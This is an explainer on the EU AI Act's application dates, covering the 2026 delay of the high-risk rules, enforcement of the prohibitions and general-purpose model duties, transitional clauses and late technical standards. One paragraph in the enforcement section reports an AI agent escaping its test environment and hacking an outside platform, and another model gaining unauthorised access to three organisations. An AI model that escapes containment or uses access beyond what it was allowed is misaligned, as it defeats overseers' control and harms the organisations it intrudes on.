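# When the EU AI Act applies: Article 113 and the delay of the high-risk rules

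## What Article 113 says, and how its dates changed in 2026

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It binds companies and public bodies in all member states. Article 113, the last article, sets different start dates for different parts of the Act. The EU legislature rewrote that article in July 2026, days before the largest block of rules was due to start. The heaviest duties, those for "high-risk" AI systems, now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for others.

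### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, made when the Commission was preparing its proposal for the Act, that 85% of AI systems carry no duties.

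The prohibited practices in Article 5 are at the other end. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its overview of the law, lists nine. The ninth prohibition, added in 2026, covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

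Between these two groups are the high-risk systems, which fall into two kinds. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas and includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating a loan applicant's credit. These are called Annex III systems, or "stand-alone" systems by lawyers. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. These are called Annex I systems, or "embedded" systems. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Both kinds carry the same core duties, including risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight.

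Two further sets of rules apply independently of this scheme. Under Article 50's transparency duties, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated content must be detectable as such. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A model becomes a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

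Most duties fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the employer who screens applicants with it is a deployer.

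### Entry into force and application

An EU regulation commonly has two kinds of starting date. Entry into force is the day it becomes part of EU law. Application is the later day from which a given provision binds those it addresses. Between the two, companies can read what the provision will require, but nobody can breach it yet. Some time limits still run from entry into force. For example, the Commission's power to adopt many of the Act's delegated acts, which are secondary rules that supplement or update a law, lasts five years from that day.

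Under Article 113, the AI Act entered into force on the twentieth day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal. It was published on 12 July 2024, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the Parliament's research service. With 13 July as the first day, the twentieth is 1 August 2024. Eurlexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), a legal database entry, gives the same date.

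### The original timetable

In its 2024 wording, which Prighter's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces, Article 113 had one general rule and three exceptions. The general rule was application from 2 August 2026. Everything that the exceptions left out fell under it:

- the high-risk rules in Chapter III, as far as they concerned Annex III systems;
- the transparency duties in Chapter IV;
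- the measures in support of innovation in Chapter VI, such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision;
- the EU database of high-risk systems in Chapter VIII;
- most of Chapter IX, on monitoring systems after sale and on market surveillance;
- the remaining chapters on codes of conduct, delegated powers and final provisions.

Point (a) brought Chapters I and II forward to 2 February 2025. Chapter I sets out the Act's scope and definitions, and a duty on AI literacy, which is about what staff know about the AI they work with. Chapter II consists of the prohibitions in Article 5.

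Point (b) set 2 August 2025 as the start date for Section 4 of Chapter III, which covers notified bodies (the independent organisations that check products against EU requirements) and the national authorities that designate them. It set the same date for Chapter V on GPAI duties, Chapter VII on governance, Chapter XII on penalties, and Article 78 of Chapter IX on confidentiality. Point (b) excluded Article 101 of Chapter XII, which empowers the Commission to fine providers of GPAI models. That article therefore took the general date, a year after the duties it enforces.

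Point (c) set the latest start date, 2 August 2027, for "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation". This gave Annex I systems a year more than Annex III systems. The phrase "the corresponding obligations" did not specify a chapter or section, and its removal in 2026 is important to the discussion below.

The legislature gave its reasons in recital 179, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles and are not themselves binding. The European Commission's *Recital 179* has the full text. The prohibitions came first because the risks were unacceptable. The legislature conceded that they would not have full effect until the enforcement bodies were in place, but said that applying them early could already influence other proceedings, "such as in civil law". For example, a claimant might rely on a ban in court before any regulator could enforce it.

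The rules on notified bodies and governance came next because the bodies and procedures for assessing systems had to be in place before August 2026, when providers would need them. The legislature justified the early date for GPAI models by the rapid pace of technology and adoption. It also wanted codes of practice, which providers could use to demonstrate compliance, ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. The penalty chapter had to apply before the general date because member states had to write their penalty rules and notify them to the Commission by then.

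Recital 179 gives no reason for the extra year for Annex I systems. The closest to an official reason appeared two years later in recital 40 of the amending law, which links the distinction between the two groups to the time needed for adaptation.

### The amended text

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, on 27 July. Recital 46 justifies the short interval by the "imminent general application" of the AI Act, which was due on 2 August. If the amendment had entered into force a week later, the rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply and then stopped applying.

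The legislature did not change the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, stresses this point. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), a note by the law firm Reed Smith, warns against dismissing that date, since the transparency duties of Article 50 started then, and against assuming that the whole Act began to apply that day.

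The delay is in point (c), whose new version covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* shows it in place with the rest of the article. Section 1 contains the classification rules, including Article 6, Section 2 the technical requirements, and Section 3 the duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. All three sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The legislature attributed the delay in recital 40 to late standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities.

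Article 6(5), which obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on how to classify systems, is an exception to the deferral. Postponing it would have delayed the guidelines along with the rules they explain. The Commission had already missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*), and it opened a consultation on a draft only on 19 May. Oddly, the deadline fell six months before Article 6(5) itself was to apply under Article 113.

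The legislature also changed point (a) to delay the new bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material. It placed these bans in Article 5(1), as points (ba) and (bb), and Article 5 belongs to a chapter that has applied since February 2025. Without a separate date, the bans would have bound providers as soon as the amending regulation entered into force. Point (a) now sets 2 December 2026 for the bans and the accompanying paragraphs 5(1a) and 5(1b). The extra months matter because the bans cover providers of purpose-built "nudification" apps and also providers whose systems can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

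Under a new point (d), Articles 102 to 110 apply from 27 July 2026, six days before the general date. These articles amend nine other EU laws, on subjects from civil aviation to motor vehicles. Article 108, for instance, requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to such sectors, which are listed in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the high-risk requirements are applied through each sector's own law. The amending regulation also moved machinery into Section B.

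| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters I and II (general provisions, prohibitions) | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb), 5(1a) and (1b) (new bans) | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Chapter III Section 4, Chapters V, VII and XII, Article 78 (notified bodies, GPAI models, governance, penalties, confidentiality) | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
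| Article 101 (fines for GPAI providers) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 102 to 110 (changes to other EU laws) | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 6(5) (classification guidelines) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Chapter III Sections 1 to 3, Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Chapter III Sections 1 to 3, Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
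| Everything else, including Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The delay is sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a commentary by the law firm William Fry, gives the same figures. A company that makes both kinds of system now has eight months between its two deadlines instead of twelve.

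Some articles of the Act set their own deadlines for particular tasks, separate from the dates in Article 113. The deadline for member states to set up a regulatory sandbox, for example, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, although the chapter on sandboxes has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 111 contains the transitional clauses for systems and models already on the market, including a short extension for the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, therefore advises companies to identify their role, the relevant provision and the specific duty before they look up a date.

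### High-risk rules outside the deferred sections

The new point (c) is narrower than the old one in one respect. It defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but much of the rest of the Act also contains duties concerning high-risk systems. Section 5 of Chapter III covers registration in the EU database and conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. Chapter IX requires providers to monitor their systems after sale (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions made with an Annex III system demand an explanation from the deployer. The deferral doesn't cover these provisions, so formally they have all applied since 2 August 2026.

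The old point (c) delayed all "corresponding obligations" for Annex I systems, anywhere in the Act, until August 2027. The amendment removed those words. Read literally, it therefore brings some providers' duties forward by a year, although it was meant to give them more time. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database that tracks digital regulation, reflects this reading and lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable to providers of Annex I systems from 2 August 2026.

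The Commission had given a different answer before the law passed, when officials from the member states asked what would happen to provisions such as Article 86 if the high-risk chapter were postponed. In slides of 15 December 2025, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said that as long as Section 1 does not apply, Article 6 does not apply either, so no AI system counts as high-risk. Duties elsewhere in the Act may then formally apply, but they "do not yet have practical effect", because nobody is subject to them.

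Those slides were about the proposal, and a Commission presentation does not bind a court. Their reasoning still applies to the adopted law, because Parliament and the Council deferred the same three sections, and the only provision they exempted from the deferral, Article 6(5), does not classify any system as high-risk. According to William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also treat Articles 6(1) and 6(2) themselves as postponed.

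The literal reading is hard to apply. A conformity assessment tests a system against the requirements of Section 2, and post-market monitoring tracks whether the system still meets them. Until Section 2 applies, a provider would be measuring its system against requirements that do not bind it. The wording gives the literal reading some support, because point (c) refers to systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(2)", as if the classification already existed. But the phrase serves to match each group of systems with its date.

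Other parts of the amending regulation also fit the Commission's answer better. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans. That is three months before the first high-risk date, but thirteen months after the monitoring duty would have begun on the literal reading. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's calendar of the new dates, advises companies to align their monitoring and incident processes with that guidance. The Commission must also add the substance of Articles 72 and 73 to machinery law by 2 August 2028, and recital 42 says that date was chosen to match the start of the relevant high-risk rules.

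One registration duty applies to providers whose systems are *not* high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. Article 49(2), in Section 5, still requires the provider to register that system. The argument that no system is high-risk yet therefore does not rule out this duty by itself. However, the duty depends on the provider having used Article 6(3), which is in the deferred Section 1, so it too should not apply before December 2027.

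In the meantime, though, the amended Article 43(3) in Section 5 allows notified bodies that already work under EU product law to assess high-risk AI systems, on certain conditions, for eighteen months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, half a year before the rules for Annex I systems start, so it helps with those systems only if providers seek assessments before they need them. The Commission's point about practical effect therefore holds for the duties of providers and deployers, but powers and procedures in Section 5 can already operate.

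On this reading, the remaining provisions don't need their own starting dates. Annex III systems legally become high-risk when Article 6(2) begins to apply on 2 December 2027, and the duties on registration, monitoring, incident reports and explanations begin to apply to them that day. Annex I systems become high-risk on 2 August 2028, when the duties relevant to them begin to apply.

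## When each rule can be enforced, and what happens to systems already on the market

Article 113 sets the date from which each provision binds companies and public bodies. Authorities can act against a breach only once the relevant enforcement rules apply, and those rules are in other chapters and have their own start dates. The first prohibitions and the duties on GPAI models applied well before authorities could punish breaches.

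### The prohibitions before August 2026

The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The penalties chapter followed on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name the authorities that would supervise the Act. An employer who used emotion recognition on staff in the spring of 2025, without a medical or safety reason, was therefore breaking EU law, but nobody could fine them under the Act.

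From August 2025, a member state could in principle impose fines if it had an authority and penalty rules in place, though many states were late in setting these up. However, most of Chapter IX, which contains the Act's market surveillance powers, did not apply until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives that date as the start of enforcement for the prohibitions, eighteen months after they became binding.

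In the meantime, Article 5 could be enforced mainly through national courts. An EU regulation is law in every member state without national legislation, so a claimant could ask a judge to apply Article 5 directly. The employee in the example might have sought an order to stop the monitoring, and a competitor might have argued that a banned practice was unfair competition. The Act gives claimants no right to damages, so remedies depended on national law.

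### GPAI models: a year of duties without fines

Providers of GPAI models also had a year of duties that the Commission could not enforce, starting on 2 August 2025. They had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models also had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The investigative powers in Chapter IX and the fines in Article 101 both took effect on that date.

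Over the year, the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, received information from providers and held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" on how they dealt with systemic risk. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

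Private claims were probably harder under the rules for model providers than under Article 5, because many of the providers' duties concern documents for authorities. A company building a product on someone else's model had a better case, since the model's provider owes it certain information.

A provider that owed a training summary in August 2025 and had still not published one a year later was in breach on the day the Commission's powers began.

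### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office now supervises GPAI models, AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover most other systems.

For GPAI models, the Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and require corrective measures (Article 93) (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The evaluation unit had only 36 people in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

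The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, found them more demanding than the title "Simple request for information" suggested. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

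Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect the models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can issue another and then fine the company for failing to reply.

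Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The difficulty is probably that Chapter V is aimed at models on the EU market, and a developer may test a model long before releasing it.

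Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But in late November the Commission was asking more questions, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, fines and removal from the market follow where necessary. The letter suggests that the Commission had not yet gone beyond requests.

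### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 began to apply on the same day as the first prohibitions. In its original form, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who used AI systems on their behalf. It covered every AI system, including low-risk ones, so it applied to an accounting firm using a chatbot as well as a hospital using a diagnostic tool.

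The legislature reworded the article with effect from 27 July 2026. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislature explained in recital 8 that the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. A firm that offers suitable training can therefore comply even if some employees learn little from it, but doing nothing is still a breach. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

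Article 99, the general article on penalties, sets no specific maximum fine for breaching the literacy duty in Article 4, so for most companies the consequences depend on national law. But a new Article 75c lets the AI Office fine companies whose systems fall under it, up to the same €15 million or 3%, for infringing "any applicable provision" of the Act, which, as worded, includes the literacy duty.

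### The two prohibitions of December 2026

The newest prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material and does not require an identifiable victim. Recital 11 makes clear that the legislature also meant it to cover wholly synthetic material.

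For providers, the bans cover purpose-built apps, and they cover other systems only if those systems can make such material without significant technical modification and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or learns of. So an ordinary image generator is lawful if its safeguards are adequate, even if someone occasionally bypasses them.

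A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so accidental output does not count. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the bans do not seem to cover a teenager who uses an app at home to "undress" a classmate. Criminal law may still apply, and the bans do not prevent a prosecution or remove any national remedy the victim has for breach of privacy or image rights.

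The first ban does not cover cartoonish depictions, or edits, such as a new background, that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. The second ban allows for defences under national law, for example for police investigations and tests of whether a system complies.

Unlike the first eight prohibitions, these two took effect with penalties already in place. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The Commission has not yet issued final guidelines and is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day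 after the ban began, though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

### Article 111: systems and models already on the market

The prohibitions apply to those websites even if they were operating before the prohibitions took effect, because the transitional clauses in Article 111 do not exempt existing systems from them. For several other rules, it matters a great deal when a system or model first reached the EU market.

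| System or model | On the market before | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI components of large EU IT systems (Annex X) | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems | "the date of application of Chapter III" | Exempt unless the design changes significantly from that date |
| Other high-risk systems intended for public authorities | "the date of application of Chapter III" | Must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
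| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | Must comply with the marking duty by 2 December 2026 |

The large IT systems are EU databases for borders, visas, asylum and police cooperation, such as the Schengen Information System. The copy of Article 111(1) in *EU AI Act* shows a cut-off of 2 August 2027 for them, which the legislature did not change in 2026. An AI component that reaches the market in October 2027 is too late for this clause but still ahead of the new high-risk date. It seems to fall under the rule for public authorities, whose deadline of 2 August 2030 is, oddly, almost five months earlier than the deadline for older components.

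### High-risk systems and the type-and-model test

The clause gives other high-risk systems a lasting exemption. The original version, which Springlex reproduces, covered systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The legislature replaced that fixed date with a reference to the date Chapter III starts to apply, so the cut-off was delayed along with the high-risk rules.

Suppose a company first sells a recruitment tool in March 2027 and never changes it. Under the 2024 text, the tool would have missed the exemption by seven months, and the provider would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale. The amended text moves the cut-off for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so the tool is exempt indefinitely. The delay gives providers of such tools sixteen extra months to prepare, and also lets them keep any system launched in those months outside the high-risk rules permanently.

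The exemption also covers copies that the company sells later. Under recital 39 of the 2026 law, it depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" lawfully reached the EU market. Further units of the same type and model need no extra certification as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy the recruitment tool in 2030 and the system would still be exempt, as would the employer from the deployer's high-risk duties. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply.

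This gives providers a reason to sell at least one unit before the cut-off and then leave the design unchanged. The test is easier to apply to machines made in identical copies than to software updated every few weeks. Recital 39 refers first to a design that "remains unchanged" and then to a "significant change", so it is unclear how small updates should be treated. The article requires a significant change and prevails over the recital, so routine fixes should not end the exemption.

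Suppose the company redesigns the tool in March 2028. If the change is significant, the provider must comply fully, including with the conformity assessment. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An exempt tool never had an initial assessment, so the first part of the definition cannot be applied to it. In practice, a change will probably count as significant if it affects what the high-risk requirements protect, such as accuracy or human oversight, or gives the tool a new purpose. A new model that ranks applicants differently might well count, but a new layout would not. The same redesign in October 2027 would not have triggered these obligations, because only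 changes from the cut-off onwards count.

If the company makes the tool for a public authority, the exemption is temporary. The provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes, and a significant redesign in March 2028 would make the duties apply from then. The legislature did not move the 2030 deadline, so public bodies with Annex III systems have two years and eight months between the cut-off and the deadline, instead of the four years in the 2024 text. The clause refers to systems "intended to be used by public authorities", so it is less clear whether the deadline applies when a city council buys a tool designed for private employers.

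### Which date is "the date of application of Chapter III"?

The new cut-off is worded as if Chapter III had a single date of application, but it has several. Section 4 has applied since August 2025 and Section 5 since August 2026, while Sections 1 to 3 apply from December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for Annex I systems. Recital 39 does little to clarify which date is meant, since it refers to "the date specified in Article 111(2)", and Article 111(2) no longer specifies one.

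The cut-off for the exemption cannot be any of the dates in 2025 or 2026, because the exemption would then be no wider than before and the legislature would have had no reason to replace the fixed date. It also cannot be a single date in August 2028, because that would exempt a recruitment tool launched in March 2028, three months after the high-risk rules started to apply to such tools.

The remaining possibilities are that each kind of system has its own cut-off or that 2 December 2027 is the cut-off for both. The recruitment tool is treated the same either way. The difference matters for an Annex I system, such as AI for a surgical robot, that first reaches the market between 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. That system is exempt if the cut-offs are separate, but if there is only one, its provider must comply from August 2028.

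The singular "the date" supports a single cut-off, and so does the history of the clause. The 2024 text used 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, although the rules for Annex I systems started a year later. But separate cut-offs are the more natural reading because they fit the stated purpose better. Recital 39 refers to systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, and for a surgical robot those provisions start to apply in August 2028. Still, a provider planning a launch in the eight months between the two possible cut-offs cannot be sure that a court would agree. If the cut-offs are separate, the one for Annex I systems has moved by two years, while the start of their rules has moved by one.

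### GPAI models and content generators

The remaining clauses give extra time but no lasting exemption. A provider that released a GPAI model in June 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. A provider that released one in September 2025 had to comply from the day of release, and the Commission has been able to fine it since 2 August 2026. The extra time applies to the older model and does not carry over to a successor that counts as a new model.

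The extra time for content generators has just run out. A provider that launched an image generator in July 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to make its output detectable in machine-readable form, while one that launched in September 2026 had to do so from the first day. Reed Smith notes that images made before 2 August 2026 don't have to be marked retroactively.

The four extra months applied only to this marking duty. A deployer who published a deepfake in October 2026 had to label it as such, even if it came from the July generator and carried no machine-readable mark. The law firm Morgan Lewis therefore reportedly told deployers to ask their suppliers whether they were relying on the extra time.

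## Why the high-risk date came under pressure

The 2024 timetable for the high-risk rules depended on other work being finished before 2 August 2026. Standards organisations had to write technical standards. Member states had to appoint authorities to supervise the rules and approve notified bodies to certify the systems that need outside assessment. All of this work ran late, but companies that wanted a delay talked mostly about the standards.

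### What the standards are for

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. The provider of a CV-sorting tool must use "sufficiently representative" training data and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act provides no method for measuring either and sets no threshold. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the standards process, treats this generality as deliberate and finds the requirements hard to implement without standards.

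EU product law has worked this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions. The legislature sets the essential requirements, and the Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to supply the technical detail. Commission officials check the finished standard and, if satisfied, cite it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

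If a regulator doubts the CV tool's accuracy, a provider that followed the standard can point to the tests it sets, and the regulator has to show why those tests weren't enough. Without a standard, the provider has to defend tests it chose itself.

### How the standards fell behind

In May 2023, a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write the standards. They missed the first deadline of April 2025. That month, Euronews (2025) reported that the standards, by then scheduled for August 2025, would not be ready until 2026.

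In June 2025 the Commission issued an updated request. European Parliament Research gives the new deadline as August 2025 and says that CEN and CENELEC missed it too. But *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a set of slides that CEN-CENELEC prepared for member states' officials, gives the deadline as August 2026. The later date seems more likely, because CEN-CENELEC had already said in April that it needed until 2026. By August 2026 it had finished only one standard.

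The delay is partly due to the size of the job. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a standards group called the AIQI Consortium, describes hundreds of experts arguing over working methods, participation rules and governance.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard could also skip its final formal vote if the public consultation went well, and comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version. Several members of the technical committee warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS (2025).

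The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, meaning their internal procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, so the presumption of compliance it gives is less than two months old. The provider of the CV tool can use EN 18286 to show that the company is properly organised, but not that the tool is accurate or its data representative.

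CEN and CENELEC were still developing the remaining standards on 21 October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. These include the standard on risk management, which was next in line for consultation a year earlier. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the consultation on EN 18286 was under way in November 2025. That standard therefore took about eleven months from consultation to citation. At the same pace, a standard whose consultation starts after January 2027 would miss the new high-risk date of 2 December 2027. A standard that arrives in autumn 2027 would leave companies little time to apply it. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case the standards are late again.

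### Authorities, notified bodies and guidelines

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules. Its explanatory memorandum lists delays in designating both authorities and conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that can become notified bodies. Some countries were still passing the necessary laws in 2026. Ireland, for example, was working on a bill to set up a national AI office by 1 August, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time* (2026).

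The problem remained in July 2026. In recital 2 of the amending regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislature still said that late governance and conformity assessment frameworks "at national level" had made the burden heavier than expected. It also let existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI for eighteen months, which suggests that it expected too few new bodies to be approved.

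The Commission missed the February 2026 deadline for its own guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, then missed a second date before publishing a draft in May. It seems not to have published a final version by early December. Companies need these guidelines early in their preparations, because a provider that can't tell whether its system is high-risk doesn't know whether to prepare at all. In November 2025 the Commission was also still preparing guidelines on the high-risk requirements, the duties of providers and deployers, and what counts as a substantial modification.

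### The campaign to "stop the clock"

The slogan "stop the clock" came from environmental law, where a short amending directive known by that name postponed parts of the EU's rules on sustainability reporting and corporate due diligence in April 2025. The Polish government, which held the Council presidency until the end of June, proposed considering the same kind of delay for other laws that were already final. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) notes that the proposal included the enforcement provisions of the AI Act.

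In late June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, urged EU leaders to pause the Act. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules "confusing" and warned that they could hold back innovation, according to Tech Defused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act*.

European industry added to the pressure on 3 July with an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, which Silicon Canals describes as a coalition of more than 120 industrial leaders and AI companies. They included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. Press reports count 44 signatures (SiliconANGLE, *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act*, 2025), 46 (Heise, *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause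 in AI Act implementation*) or 49 (Quinn, *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*). Heise notes that lobbying against the Act had until then come mainly from large American companies, which made the letter harder to dismiss as foreign pressure.

The letter asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties on GPAI models due in August 2025, which were then thirty days away (Euronews, 2025). The signatories wanted time for "reasonable implementation by companies" and for "further simplification of the new rules". Simplification went beyond waiting for standards because it meant revising the law's content.

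China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, also reported that the US government and American technology companies had lobbied for a delay, and that the day before the letter appeared, EU representatives had met such companies to discuss a simpler version of the law. This is thin evidence for how much American pressure influenced the outcome. The Commission did not cite that pressure among its reasons for the delay.

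The Commission rejected the companies' request the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said "There is no stop the clock" and also ruled out a grace period or a pause, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) reports. His reason was that the deadlines were set in law. The refusal still left some room for a delay. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission had ruled out a "generalised" grace period "at this stage", and the Commission was already consulting on the high-risk rules. Commissioner Virkkunen had also said, in remarks quoted by Smith, that standards and guidelines were needed before the Act started to apply.

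Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president who had written an influential report on EU competitiveness in 2024, made a narrower demand on 16 September 2025. He called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood, but did not ask to suspend the GPAI duties, which had begun six weeks earlier.

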